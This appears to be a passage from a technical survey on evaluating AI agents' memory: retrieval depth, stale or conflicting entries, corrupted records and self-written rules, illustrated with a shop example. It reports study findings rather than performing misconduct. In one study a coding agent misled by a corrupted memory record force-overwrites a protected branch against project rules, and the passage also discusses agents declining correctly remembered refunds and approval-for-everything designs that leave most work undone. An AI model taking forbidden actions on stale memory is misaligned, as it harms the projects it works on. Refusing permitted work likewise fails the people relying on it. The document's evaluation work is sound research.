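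Where researchers did measure answers, more entries helped up to a point:

- *MemMachine* (2026), by the developers of the system it describes, reports 87.0% on LongMemEval with k = 20, 91.2% with k = 30 and 89.0% with k = 50. The last drop is only 11 of 500 questions and might be chance. The best k also depended on the model, and GPT-5-mini coped better with extra entries than GPT-5 did.
- In *According to Me* (2026), scores were almost flat between k = 2 and k = 20.
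- In *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026), accuracy with an ordinary similarity search rose from 47% at k = 10 to 58% at k = 100. A search that also worked out which period a question referred to reached 62% with k = 20, and the extra 80 entries at k = 100 added only half a point.

The last result shows that better ranking can achieve more than a larger k. Better ranking also reduces the text the model has to read, as long as the entries are of similar length.

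*EvalMem* separates three faults that pull k in different directions. The search can miss an entry that is in the store, rank it too low, or bury it among other text. For the last fault it uses a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = tokens of needed evidence retrieved ÷ all tokens retrieved

If Hanna's new address takes 15 tokens and the search returns 300 in total, the ratio is 5%. Raising k can retrieve an entry that the search missed, but it usually lowers this ratio. The shop should therefore try several values of k with the model its agent uses, and plot clean retrieval and correct answers alongside the hit rate. Before comparing values, it should remove exact copies from the results.

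### Indirect questions and distractors

Tao and colleagues also reworded the questions so that they no longer named the fact being asked about. Average accuracy fell by only 1–3 points for all six systems, and hit at 3 fell by 1–5 points. The conversations were unchanged, so every update was still stated openly. STALE's results showed that agents have much more trouble when an update is only implied.

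The wording of the entries can matter more than the wording of the question. The short forms of names that made exact matching fail in Murshed's test also hurt an ordinary embedding search, which ranked the current statement first for 11% of questions instead of 46%. A store that matched names approximately when overwriting old statements got 71% right with the short forms. Applying the same matching to the question too raised this to 83%, with no extra data. But the questions always used full names, which made matching easier than it would be with a customer who signs only "Hanna".

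Removing MemConflict's distractors, which are facts about other people, improved both retrieval and answers for all six systems. MemOS gained little, and A-Mem and Memobase gained more in retrieval. The large differences between the systems remained, so the distractors explain only part of the errors. Without them, the agent still has to choose between a user's own old and new values.

Padding the histories with unrelated conversation also made every system worse, as did moving the conflicting statements from 5–10 sessions apart to 20–25. A test in which Hanna moves house a week after giving her first address would therefore make the shop's agent look better than it is.

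### When no single entry is right

All the measures so far assume that someone can say which entries are right. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, study conflicts that the stored evidence can't settle. Their benchmark, TANGLE, has 541 cases of three kinds:

- A preference depends on circumstances that the question leaves out (193 cases).
- A habit keeps changing back and forth, so nobody can tell whether the latest version will last (121 cases).
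- Sources disagree, and it is unclear which to trust (227 cases).

In one case, a grocer asks whether her main bank account is a business account. Her accountant's printed summary lists it as personal, but two bank employees have told her it is a business account. The best response is to present both claims and suggest getting written confirmation from the bank. Hit at k doesn't work here because there is no single right entry. If any of the three statements counted as a hit, a search that returned only the employees' claims would score as a success, even though it would make the question look settled.

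Yang and colleagues instead check whether the memory system returns the whole conflict. They label the result *full* if it includes every side and the information needed to compare them, *partial* if it keeps some of the tension but lacks an important part, and *none* if the conflict is no longer visible. A full result has to include the competing claims and who made each one in the grocer example, and the earlier changes as well as the latest state for a habit.

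| System | Full conflict retrieved |
|---|---|
| Letta | 91.7% |
| Mem0 | 69.1% |
| A-Mem | 47.0% |
| MemOS | 46.2% |

MemOS, which had the best average hit rate of the six systems in MemConflict, came last on this benchmark, and Mem0 came second despite finding few true updates. Letta did well on both benchmarks. A memory system that settles conflicts when it saves entries might do well when there is one right value and badly when there isn't, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

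The label describes only the conflict, so a result labeled *none* can still contain facts that help with the request. For this reason, the tester should report the label alongside ordinary recall. When a system returned the full conflict, the models recognized and explained it about equally well regardless of the system. This suggests that most of the difference between systems arises before the model starts to answer.

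Fixed rules for choosing one side also fail. In the cases about circumstances, a majority vote among the entries was tied 28% of the time. A clear majority can also be wrong. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) simulated five sources about each user, including plans, self-reports and device records, each with its own errors. Here the answers could be compared with a true value. Majority voting got 69% of the questions right, while using the single most reliable source for each question got 77%. In 6.8% of cases, none of the sources gave the true value, so no search could have returned it.

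An agent in that position should be able to decline, and two figures together show how well it does so:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

selective accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions answered

A method that had learned each source's typical errors got 80% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, it answered 78% and got 85% of those right. The best language model answered 95% and got 71% right, so it seldom declined when it should have.

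Questions whose answer is not in the store can also test the search itself. Deng and Sinchaisri include such questions and count the retrieval as clean only if it returns no value for the requested fact. A top-k search that always returns k entries tends to fail these questions because it returns the most similar entries even when none contains the answer. The shop could test this by asking for the address of a customer named Lind who has never given one, and checking whether the search returns Hanna's address.

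## Measuring what the agent does with a wrong entry

If an agent looks up another customer named Lind and the search returns Hanna's address, no harm follows as long as the agent notices and asks. To measure how often an agent notices, a tester has to put wrong entries in its memory and watch what it does. The test entries imitate accidents such as a missed update. Hostile tampering is a different problem because an attacker can choose entries that get past the agent's checks.

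### One task, three memories

For Hanna's lamp order, the tester would make three copies of the shop's memory store. One has her current address, 9 Station Road. Another has 14 Mill Lane in its place, and the third has no address for her at all. The order, the tools, the model and all other entries stay the same. The tester runs the order on each copy many times and counts how often the agent prints the right label, prints a wrong one, or asks Hanna to confirm. Two differences matter:

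benefit of a correct entry = success with the correct entry − success with no entry

harm from a wrong entry = success with no entry − success with the wrong entry

Without the copy that has no address, the tester could calculate only the combined effect of lacking the right address and being misled by the wrong one, and could not tell the two apart.

How much a wrong entry lowers accuracy depends on how well the agent does without memory. When a stored note was the only source of the answer, the largest model that Hu and Ramachandran tested got 37% right without the note, about what guessing among three options would give. When the prompt also contained the current value, the same model got 100% right without memory. The model followed an outdated note every time in both cases, so its accuracy fell by 37 points in the first and 100 in the second.

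The lamp order is like the first case. An agent with no address for Hanna can't print the right label, so its success rate without memory is about zero and a wrong entry can't lower it. The tester has to count wrong labels and questions to Hanna separately, because only those counts show the harm.

### One wrong record in a coding agent's memory

In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on 150 coding tasks with GPT-5.6-sol. In one example, the agent's memory lists a branch of the code as unprotected, although the project has since protected it. The agent then tries to overwrite the branch by force, which the rules forbid, instead of submitting its changes for review. The right response was to act in 125 of the tasks and to stop in the other 25. Fixed checks decided whether each outcome was correct and safe.

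These counts follow from the published percentages:

| Memory and safeguard | Actions completed (of 125) | Correct stops (of 25) | Runs with an unsafe action (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 96 | 25 | 0 |
| Corrupted record | 34 | 24 | 64 |
| Record removed | 44 | 24 | 14 |
| Corrupted record, approval required | 29 | 25 | 0 |
| Corrupted record, approval with reasons | 37 | 24 | 0 |
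| Corrupted record, StateWise | 116 | 24 | 0 |

Corrupting one record cut the number of correct outcomes from 121 to 58 out of 150. Removing the record instead left 68, so most of the loss came from lacking the right information, and being misled accounted for only 10 more. The agent acted unsafely in 64 runs with the record corrupted and 14 with it removed. By a rough calculation that treats the runs as independent, the difference in correct outcomes could be chance, but the difference in unsafe actions is too large for that. The corrupted record therefore did its damage mainly by making the agent act unsafely. Of the 25 tasks that called for a stop, 24 ended correctly, so at least 63 of the 64 unsafe runs were on tasks that called for an action.

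In other settings, deleting a false entry can be enough to improve performance. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left agents on a simulated island for 30 hours with a body, a notes folder and no assigned task. When the researchers later deleted a false belief from the notes, performance on a test task improved. One agent had recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed, then tried at a greater height and found that it could. An agent on the island can often discover the truth for itself once the false note is gone, whereas many of the coding tasks seem to have needed a fact that the agent did not look up.

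StateWise, the researchers' own system, runs before any action that would change something outside the agent. It removes or alters one record at a time and has the model plan again. If the planned action changes, the record matters to the decision, so StateWise checks it against the live system or asks the developer. It then corrects the record and has the model plan once more. In sequences of four tasks, agents whose memory StateWise had repaired completed 93% of the later tasks correctly and safely, while agents that kept the corrupted record completed 1%.

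StateWise completed more actions from a corrupted record (116) than the ordinary agent did from a correct one (96). Undoing the corruption can't explain all of that advantage, so the extra checks and questions probably fixed other mistakes too. Peng and colleagues used simulated developers and corrupted only one record at a time.

StateWise's replanning step is a useful measurement in itself, because it applies the removal test for duplicates to a single decision. If the shop removes Hanna's address from the context and the label changes, the agent was probably relying on that entry.

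### MERIT's measures

The largest of these studies is MERIT, by Mishra and Mishra, with 23,440 scored sessions across three domains and a leak check on every task that depends on memory. Some tasks need one fact, some need several, and the hardest need the latest value of a fact that has changed. The study compares six memory conditions:

| Condition | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| None | nothing from earlier sessions |
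| Full history | transcripts of all earlier sessions |
| Retrieval | past text found by an embedding search |
| Summary | a summary that a model rewrites after each session |
| Fact store | extracted facts, with new values replacing old ones |
| Hybrid | the fact store plus retrieval |

Besides the success rate, the study has three main measures:

ignore rate = 1 − (tasks in which the agent's tool calls contain all the right values ÷ tasks in which its memory supplied them)

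stale-memory harm = success with clean memory − success with corrupted memory

utility per dollar = (success with memory − success without it) ÷ (cost with memory − cost without it)

On facts that had changed, the embedding search gave GPT-4.1-mini the right value in 55 tasks, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. The ignore rate is 1 − 30/55, or 45%. The 95% confidence interval would be about 32% to 59% if the tasks were independent, but they come in linked groups, so the real uncertainty is larger.

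The scores rise in steps of five points, which suggests 20 tasks in each domain and 60 in all. On that assumption, the search supplied the right value 92% of the time, and the agent used it in 55% of those cases. Multiplying the two gives about 50%, which matches the average success rate. About 25 of the 30 failures would then have happened even though the search had supplied the right value.

The name "ignore rate" is slightly misleading. The search often returned both the old and new values, and Mishra and Mishra saw agents choose the old value, average the two, or ask the user. For the shop, asking Hanna is a minor nuisance, while choosing the old address sends her lamp to the wrong house. The ignore rate counts both the same, so a tester should report them separately.

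Agents also make errors for reasons other than conflicting values. On tasks that needed several facts, even agents with the full history left at least one unused in up to half of the cases. They tended to act on the facts closest to the wording of the task.

### Updated facts, the hybrid and stale records

In the pilot, retrieval scored 90–100% when a task needed one unchanged fact and 35–70% when the fact had changed. The larger experiment repeated the changed-fact tasks with three models. Each cell gives success in customer support, IT operations and personal errands, in that order:

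| Memory | GPT-4.1-mini (three seeds) | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 70% / 38% / 37% | 70% / 45% / 60% | 90% / 95% / 30% |
| Summary | 98% / 80% / 100% | 100% / 90% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Fact store | 93% / 90% / 90% | 100% / 100% / 90% | 100% / 100% / 70% |

With the full history, every model scored 100%, so the models could work out the latest value when they saw the changes in order. Retrieval failed in at least one domain for each model, but the domains differed between models. A team that tested retrieval only with Haiku on customer support would have missed the 30% result on errands.

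The summary's advantage over retrieval is the best-supported result in the study. Across the three domains, the summary beat retrieval by 44 points with GPT-4.1-mini, 38 with GPT-4.1 and 28 with Haiku, and all three differences were highly significant. In a later check with Claude Sonnet 5 on customer support, retrieval scored 75%, while the summary and the fact store both scored 100%.

More surprisingly, the hybrid scored lower on changed facts than the fact store in all three domains of the pilot (50–80% against 75–100%), although it contained the same fact store. This is probably because its retrieval half brought back old values that the fact store had replaced. Mishra and Mishra report no significance test for this comparison, and with 20 tasks per domain, each task is worth five points. With Sonnet 5, the gap was 10 points, or two tasks.

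For the corruption test, the software added stale, contradictory or distracting records to the customer-support memory, at rates of 10% and 30%. Stale records at the 30% rate lowered the hybrid's success by 25 points, the only drop that was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (*p* = 0.030). The fact store's success fell by 20 points, but that drop was not significant after the correction. Contradictory and distracting records had small effects that could be due to chance. If these runs also had 20 tasks each, the 25-point drop amounts to five tasks, in one domain and with one model.

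An earlier version of the fact store, which used fixed patterns to pick out facts, lost at most five points to stale records. The patterns rejected many of the corrupted records that the language model in the later version accepted, so some of the harm began when the memory saved the record, before the agent had to decide anything. Switching from patterns to a language model also cut success on IT tasks with several facts from 100% to 40%, so a MERIT score depends on the implementation as much as on the type of memory.

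Full history was the most reliable condition when facts had changed, but the best alternative in each domain gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much extra success per dollar.

### Which wrong entries do the most harm

A memory can be cluttered, contradictory or plainly false. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, compared the three on four office tasks, such as keeping track of conference dates and sorting email. They moved key requirements from the instructions into the agent's memory, then added irrelevant entries, plausible but false ones, or conflicting versions of the same facts. A program scored the final state of the calendar, files and other tools out of 100. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-Plus:

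| Task | Clean memory | Irrelevant entries | False entries | Conflicting versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference tracker | 77 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Benchmark administration | 85 | 56 | 35 | 49 |
| Competitor report | 62 | 57 | 55 | 55 |
| Email sorting | 45 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Average | 67.3 | 44.0 | 33.8 | 37.3 |

Irrelevant entries lowered the score by 23.3 points on average, conflicting versions by 30.0 and false entries by 33.5. Much of this comes from the conference tracker task, where the score fell by 54 points whichever kind of entry the researchers added. Without that task, the average losses are 13.0, 22.0 and 26.7 points. False entries still do the most harm, but four tasks are too few to establish that order. The researchers also didn't run the agent without memory, so the results don't show whether it would have done better with an empty store than with one containing false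 entries.

Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Makes the Difference*, sorted entries more finely, by the role each one plays for a particular question. An *answer* entry contains the answer. A *clarifying* entry identifies whom or what the question is about, and an *enriching* one adds useful detail. A *distracting* entry looks relevant but misleads, and an *irrelevant* one is off topic. GPT-5 assigned the roles, GPT-4o answered from the entries, and OpenAI's o3 marked the answers. The main measure is an improvement rate:

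improvement rate = answers that got better ÷ answers that got better or worse

A rate of 50% means no change on balance. The table compares answer entries plus one other kind with answer entries alone. The first figure in each pair is for a long version of LongMemEval, and the second is for another collection of conversations, Long-MT-Bench+:

| Entries added | Accuracy of the answer | Respect for the user's constraints |
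|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | 60% / 100% | 75% / 100% |
| Enriching | 53% / 65% | 50% / 71% |
| Distracting | 42% / 50% | 39% / 33% |
| Irrelevant | 46% / 53% | 38% / 36% |

The figures for clarifying entries look impressive but rest on few cases, because searches seldom returned any. Wang and colleagues conclude that distracting entries substantially degrade the answers. On accuracy, their own figures are close to 50%, and the improvement rate leaves out every answer that stayed the same. For a yes-or-no score,

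net effect = (2 × improvement rate − 1) × share of answers that changed

If one answer in ten changed and 42% of those changes were improvements, the net loss would be only 1.6 points. The damage to the user's constraints, such as a dislike or a budget, looks more serious, and irrelevant entries were about as harmful there as distracting ones.

Compared with having no memory, distracting entries alone improved accuracy in 86% and 75% of the answers that changed. Some of these entries probably contained part of the truth. An entry can therefore improve on having no memory but still do harm when retrieved with a better entry, so a tester who made only one of these two comparisons would misjudge it.

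The way an entry is presented can matter as much as its content. Hu and Ramachandran tested every combination of four features of an outdated note. Dating the note newer than the current source raised reliance on it by 52 and 56 points in the two larger models, and by 26 and 15 in the two smaller ones. A one-day difference was enough to raise reliance. Removing the label that marked the text as notes added 23–39 points, while an official-sounding source added only 11–14. Putting the note first made the smallest model rely on it more and the two larger ones less. A test that presents every wrong entry in the same format therefore measures how the agent reacts to that format.

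One possible defense is to rewrite the retrieved entries before the agent reads them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rosetta Memory*, trained a small model to do this for whichever large model will use the memory. They started with all the evidence needed for a question, then added up to three distracting, outdated or conflicting entries. Answers improved by an average of 4 to 13 points on one set of questions and 6 to 21 on another, depending on the model that read them. (The score measures how many words an answer shares with the key.)

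Those averages include the runs with no wrong entries, so part of the gain may come from tidier text. Better resistance to wrong entries would mean a smaller drop between zero and three wrong entries, but the printed averages don't show that drop. Each set also had only 34 questions.

### When the agent knows better

An agent can follow its memory even after working out the right answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes three such cases with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. In one, the memory held four worked arithmetic problems in which the solution doubled the total whenever the problem mentioned Tuesday. A new problem used the same wording but required only the total, which was 61. The model identified 61 as correct but still answered 122. In the other two cases, it reached the correct answers, 8 and 10, but gave 17 and 120.

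The stored examples were all correct, and the model applied their pattern to a problem it didn't fit. The shop's agent could do the same if every past order from Hanna had been a gift for her mother and it sent the lamp there too. Checking the store for false entries would find nothing wrong. The tester could look at the agent's written reasoning instead and calculate

override rate = tasks in which the agent worked out the right answer but followed the memory ÷ tasks in which it worked out the right answer

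Tran and colleagues don't report this rate, so their three cases show that the failure exists but not how common it is. They built a detector, FAME, that uses the model's internal activity to look for the failure before the model answers. Given one faithful and one misled case, FAME ranked them correctly 72–86% of the time on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking by the model's own confidence was correct 37–76% of the time. FAME needs access to the model's internals, so a team that rents a commercial model can't use it. In those tests, it also needed 20 to 50 pairs of reference questions for each type of task.

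Memory can also influence an answer without determining it. *STALE* includes questions that assume an old state, which test whether an agent objects to an outdated fact. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), however, describes agents that recognize an update but still give advice influenced by the old entry. Such an answer looks mostly correct, but removing the old entry and repeating the request would reveal the influence.

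### Agents that trust their memory too little

The opposite failure is to disregard a correct entry. In one of the coding tests by Tran and colleagues, the memory contained the command the project used, but the small Llama model wrote a different one from its training, with 95.5% confidence. Giving the model more stored examples made it follow the memory more often. This helped when the memory was right for the task, but on the arithmetic problems it made the model follow the false pattern more often.

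An agent's caution can look like forgetting. In MERIT, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to pay refunds that it remembered correctly, objecting that the record of the change "traces back only to my own confirmation messages". The objection is reasonable, because an agent's note that a customer asked for more money doesn't prove that anyone approved it. Mishra and Mishra therefore recommend comparing each model's score with its own score on the full history. If a model also declines there, the failures come from its caution rather than its memory. They saw this behavior in only one domain, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed every task under the same condition.

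Requiring approval for every action has a similar effect. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, it prevented all 64 unsafe runs but left 96 of the 125 actions undone. An agent that refused everything would also have had no unsafe runs, and would have been right in all 25 runs where stopping was correct. Overall correctness was 39% for the unprotected agent and 36% with approval, which hides the improvement in safety. A fair report needs to give the numbers of completed actions, correct stops and unsafe actions.

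### Scoring both failures together

The tester can combine over-trust and under-trust by giving the agent correct entries in some runs and wrong ones in others:

discrimination = share of correct entries the agent acts on − share of wrong entries the agent acts on

The score is the percentage of correct entries the agent follows minus the percentage of wrong entries it follows. An agent that follows every entry scores 100% − 100% = 0, and so does one that follows none. An agent scores higher only if it can tell correct entries from wrong ones. The correct entries have to be the only source of the answer. If the order form also contained Hanna's address, for example, the agent might print the right label without using its memory.

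This score treats the two mistakes as equally bad, and for a shop they aren't. Let *p* be the share of entries that are wrong, *K* the cost of a misdirected parcel and *C* the cost of bothering a customer with a question. If the agent asks about a share *s* of the wrong entries and a share *u* of the correct ones, acts on the rest, and always gets a truthful reply, then

cost per order = *p*(1 − *s*)*K* + [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*]*C*

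Here are three invented agents, with *K* = $20 and *C* = $0.50:

| Agent | *s* | *u* | Cost if 1% of entries are wrong | Cost if 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 0% | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| Always asks | 100% | 100% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Asks selectively | 90% | 10% | $0.07 | $1.25 |

The agent that always asks looks best in a test where half the entries are wrong, but it is the most expensive of the three in a shop where 1% are wrong. Tests usually contain a far higher share of wrong entries than a real memory store, because otherwise the tester would need thousands of runs to observe a few mistakes. The tester can still measure *s* and *u* on such a test, as long as the agent can't tell that wrong entries are unusually common. The shop then supplies its own *p*, which it can estimate by asking a random sample of customers whether their recorded address is still right.

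## Measuring memories of the agent's own past work

The shop can ask Hanna whether her recorded address is right, but it has nobody to ask about an entry such as "send a replacement for damaged goods without asking for a photo". Many agents save entries of this kind from their own work. A *run* is a record of what the agent did in one task, what its tools returned and whether the task succeeded. A *rule* is a lesson that a model draws from one or more runs. Researchers also call rules insights, skills or abstractions.

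### Entries without a true value

The record of a past run can be accurate even if the work was bad, and a rule that suits a $20 lamp can be bad advice for a $900 sofa. The tester can't check such entries against a current value and has only evidence of whether following them helped. Whether an entry helps can also depend on the goal. When Cloos and colleagues erased one agent's note about jumping before a throw, the agent became slower at throwing an object onto a spire but placed more objects there.

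A bad result doesn't prove that the rule is wrong, either. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a faulty rule that allowed an agent to drop a ball only at a "valid" location. The agent could never check that condition, so it kept picking up and putting down the same ball until the software deleted the clause. Another rule, which told an agent to name only the main director when a film lists several, was sound, but the search returned it for a question about a film's composer.

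Because a rule can help with one task and hurt another, average success can hide the harm. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, therefore measure the two effects separately:

gain = tasks solved only with memory ÷ tasks the agent fails without memory

regression = tasks solved only without memory ÷ tasks the agent solves without memory

Regression needs a baseline because agents don't always solve tasks they have solved before. When Lee and colleagues ran the agent again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved. A memory system with 9% regression may therefore be doing no harm.

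They also had a model examine 355 failures on tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. It traced 184 of them (52%) to an entry the agent had followed. The entry was wrong in 70 cases and didn't apply to the task in 41. In 45 the agent misused a valid entry, and in 28 it overlooked a better one. The model judged from the agents' written reasoning, which may not show the real cause.

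### How closely agents copy their past runs

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that retrieve past runs as examples. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Agent | Task | Runs retrieved per task | Tasks | Runs in the store at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | write code to answer questions about hospital records | 4 | 2,392 | 100 |
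| AgentDriver | plan a car's path for the next three seconds | 1 | 2,000 | 180 |
| CIC-IoT Agent | identify the type of attack in network traffic | 3 | 1,200 | 100 |

For each task, Xiong and colleagues measured how similar it was to the task in the retrieved run, and how similar the agent's output was to the output in that run. For EHRAgent, they measured task similarity by comparing embeddings of the two questions, and output similarity with a plagiarism score for the code. Outputs were more alike when the tasks were more alike, which they call *experience-following*.

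The main plots are weaker evidence of copying than they look, because they show running averages, and two averages that both rise as the store grows will correlate whether or not the agent copies anything. According to the appendix, the output measure for AgentDriver compares the output with the correct path instead of the retrieved one. This is probably a mistake, since storing every run raised this similarity while the driving got worse.

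Experience-following helps when the past run was good, but Xiong and colleagues name two ways it goes wrong. In *error propagation*, the agent copies a mistake from a past run, saves the result and copies it again later. Unlike in the tests with planted wrong entries, the error comes from the agent's own work. To measure the effect, they repeated the AgentDriver experiment with the same retrieved tasks but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent saved every run, and narrowed when it saved only good ones.

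In *misaligned experience replay*, the agent retrieves a past run that resembles the new task but doesn't fit it. The sign is an entry with high task similarity but low output similarity, because the agent has to produce a different output from the one in that run.

The researchers compared several rules for adding and deleting runs:

| What the store keeps | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
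|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting runs | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that pass a check against the answer key | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, without rarely retrieved runs | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, without runs that led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| The same, with both deletion rules | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |

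All three agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing new, though the difference was negligible for the CIC-IoT Agent. Filtering helped EHRAgent a great deal, even though the "model" that approved its runs was only the agent's own signal that it had finished.

The first deletion rule removes a run if the agent has retrieved it no more than α times in the latest period. For EHRAgent, α was 0 and the period was 200 tasks. The second removes a run that the agent has retrieved at least five times if the average score on the tasks it was retrieved for is at or below a threshold β. The software for the combined rule evidently deleted runs that met either condition, because it left the smallest store (248 runs for EHRAgent, against 302 and 784 for the separate rules). The printed formula instead multiplies the two conditions, which would delete only runs that met both.

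Xiong and colleagues report an average gain of 10 points over saving everything, but they don't explain how they calculated it. Selective saving and both deletion rules gained 16.9 points across the three agents when the answer key was the judge, and 4.5 when a model was the judge. The reported average may be the mean of those two figures, which is 10.7.

The 4.5 figure is closer to what a shop could expect, because a working agent has no answer key. Unreliable judges also make deletion risky. When a model scored the results, deleting runs with poor results cut the CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

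### Scoring an entry by later outcomes

A simple way to score an entry's usefulness is to average the results of the tasks that retrieved it. *When to Forget* (2026) proposes such a score, called Memory Worth, and contrasts it with fixed importance scores that a system assigns when it saves an entry. The advantage of Memory Worth is that nobody has to decide whether the entry is true.

But the score is unreliable until the agent has retrieved the entry many times. EHRAgent's threshold with the answer key was 0.7. At that threshold, a run whose tasks succeed 80% of the time in the long term still has a 26% chance of being deleted after five retrievals, because three or fewer successes would put it below 0.7. A run whose tasks succeed only half the time has a 19% chance of passing the same check. Many runs never reach five retrievals. Deleting runs that the agent hadn't retrieved in a 200-task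 period shrank EHRAgent's store from 1,012 runs to 302.

Some systems reward frequent retrieval as well as success. In Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, one of the methods tested ranks rules by

score = (successes ÷ retrievals) × ln(1 + retrievals)

A rule with three successes in three retrievals scores 1.39. A rule with 16 successes in 40 retrievals scores 1.49, so it ranks higher even though most of the tasks that used it failed.

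Scoring an entry over more retrievals doesn't remove every error. *AdMem* (2026) acknowledges that its score gives an entry credit or blame even if the agent ignored it, and that a broken tool lowers the score of every entry retrieved for that action. Difficult tasks also lower scores, so a good rule for warranty disputes will look worse than a useless rule for gift cards if disputes usually end badly.

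Always retrieving the same number of entries creates another difficulty. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that outcomes then can't settle how much credit each entry deserves. A simple model shows why. Suppose

expected success = base rate + sum of the values of the *k* retrieved entries

If a tester adds 0.1 to every entry's value and subtracts 0.1*k* from the base rate, the predictions stay the same. The tester therefore can't tell from the log alone whether the stored rules are helpful or harmful.

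The tester can avoid this problem by changing what the agent retrieves. *MemCredit* (2026) uses the same removal test as for duplicates, but runs it partway through a task, starting both versions from the same saved state. The resulting credit applies only to that situation and that set of other entries.

*Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reserves some of the retrieved places for randomly chosen entries, so that rarely retrieved ones also get a trial. It splits usefulness into two factors:

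usefulness = P(entry retrieved) × benefit when retrieved

Suppose the shop has a rule for product recalls that comes up in one task in 1,000 and raises success on it by 80 points. Its usefulness, frequency times gain, is 0.0008. A rule about greetings that comes up in every task and adds 0.2 points scores 0.002. Ranking by usefulness alone would delete the recall rule first, so the shop should also look at frequency and gain separately. It should run the random trials on copies of past tasks, because a live trial could give the agent the greeting rule instead of the recall rule when a customer has a dangerous heater.

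### A faulty rule that comes back

Deleting a bad rule may not get rid of it. Suppose the shop's agent has a rule that it can replace a broken lamp only after the courier confirms the damage. The rule is false, but the agent follows it, waits two days and then sends the lamp, and the run counts as a success. If someone later deletes the rule, the next model to look for lessons in the stored runs will find the wait in every successful replacement and write the same rule again.

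Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*. To see whether agents do better without stored rules, they tested three models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online store. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After every round, the researchers froze its memory and tested the agent on tasks it hadn't trained on. The table gives final success rates, averaged over three seeds. ReAct is an agent that alternates reasoning and actions, with no memory of earlier tasks. The last column is Anti-Persistence, the design Wang and colleagues propose.

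| Model and test | ReAct | Runs | Rules | Runs and rules | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
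| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

The title *More Memory, Worse Agents* is literally true in only one of the nine rows. With Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld, the agent that stored both runs and rules scored 7.2%, against 9.4% for ReAct, a difference of about one task out of 60. In the other eight rows it did better than ReAct, and with Gemma on ALFWorld it scored 95.3% against 72.7%.

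The paper's title better fits the narrower claim that adding rules to a store of runs lowers success. Success fell in seven of the nine rows, all except Gemma on WebShop and Gemma on ScienceWorld.

Something other than faulty rules may explain the worst row. In that row, the agent with both kinds of memory usually stopped almost immediately, averaging 1.2 model calls per task, compared with 5.3 for the agent that stored only runs. Wang and colleagues note that short runs with low success could mean the agent gave up early, but they didn't establish why.

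### Keeping the runs and discarding the rules

Anti-Persistence stores runs and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, it can show the agent similar runs as they are, extract a pattern of actions from successful runs, draft a plan from them, or draw warnings from failed ones. It discards whatever it wrote once the task is over. To choose among these four methods, it looks at up to ten similar past tasks and usually picks the method with the highest value of

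average past reward + 0.5 × √(ln *N* ÷ *n*)

where *N* is the number of tasks examined and *n* is how many of them used the method. The second term favors methods that the agent has seldom tried. The reward is the task's outcome minus a small charge for each extra model call.

This design had the best result in seven of the nine settings. The main table can't show how much of that comes from discarding rules, because Anti-Persistence also chooses its method for each task. Another experiment comes closer, since it changes only whether the system keeps what it wrote:

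| Model and test | Guidance kept | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding helped all four times, and it helped the weaker model most. This is evidence that stored rules do harm, but the harm could come simply from rules appearing in tasks they don't fit.

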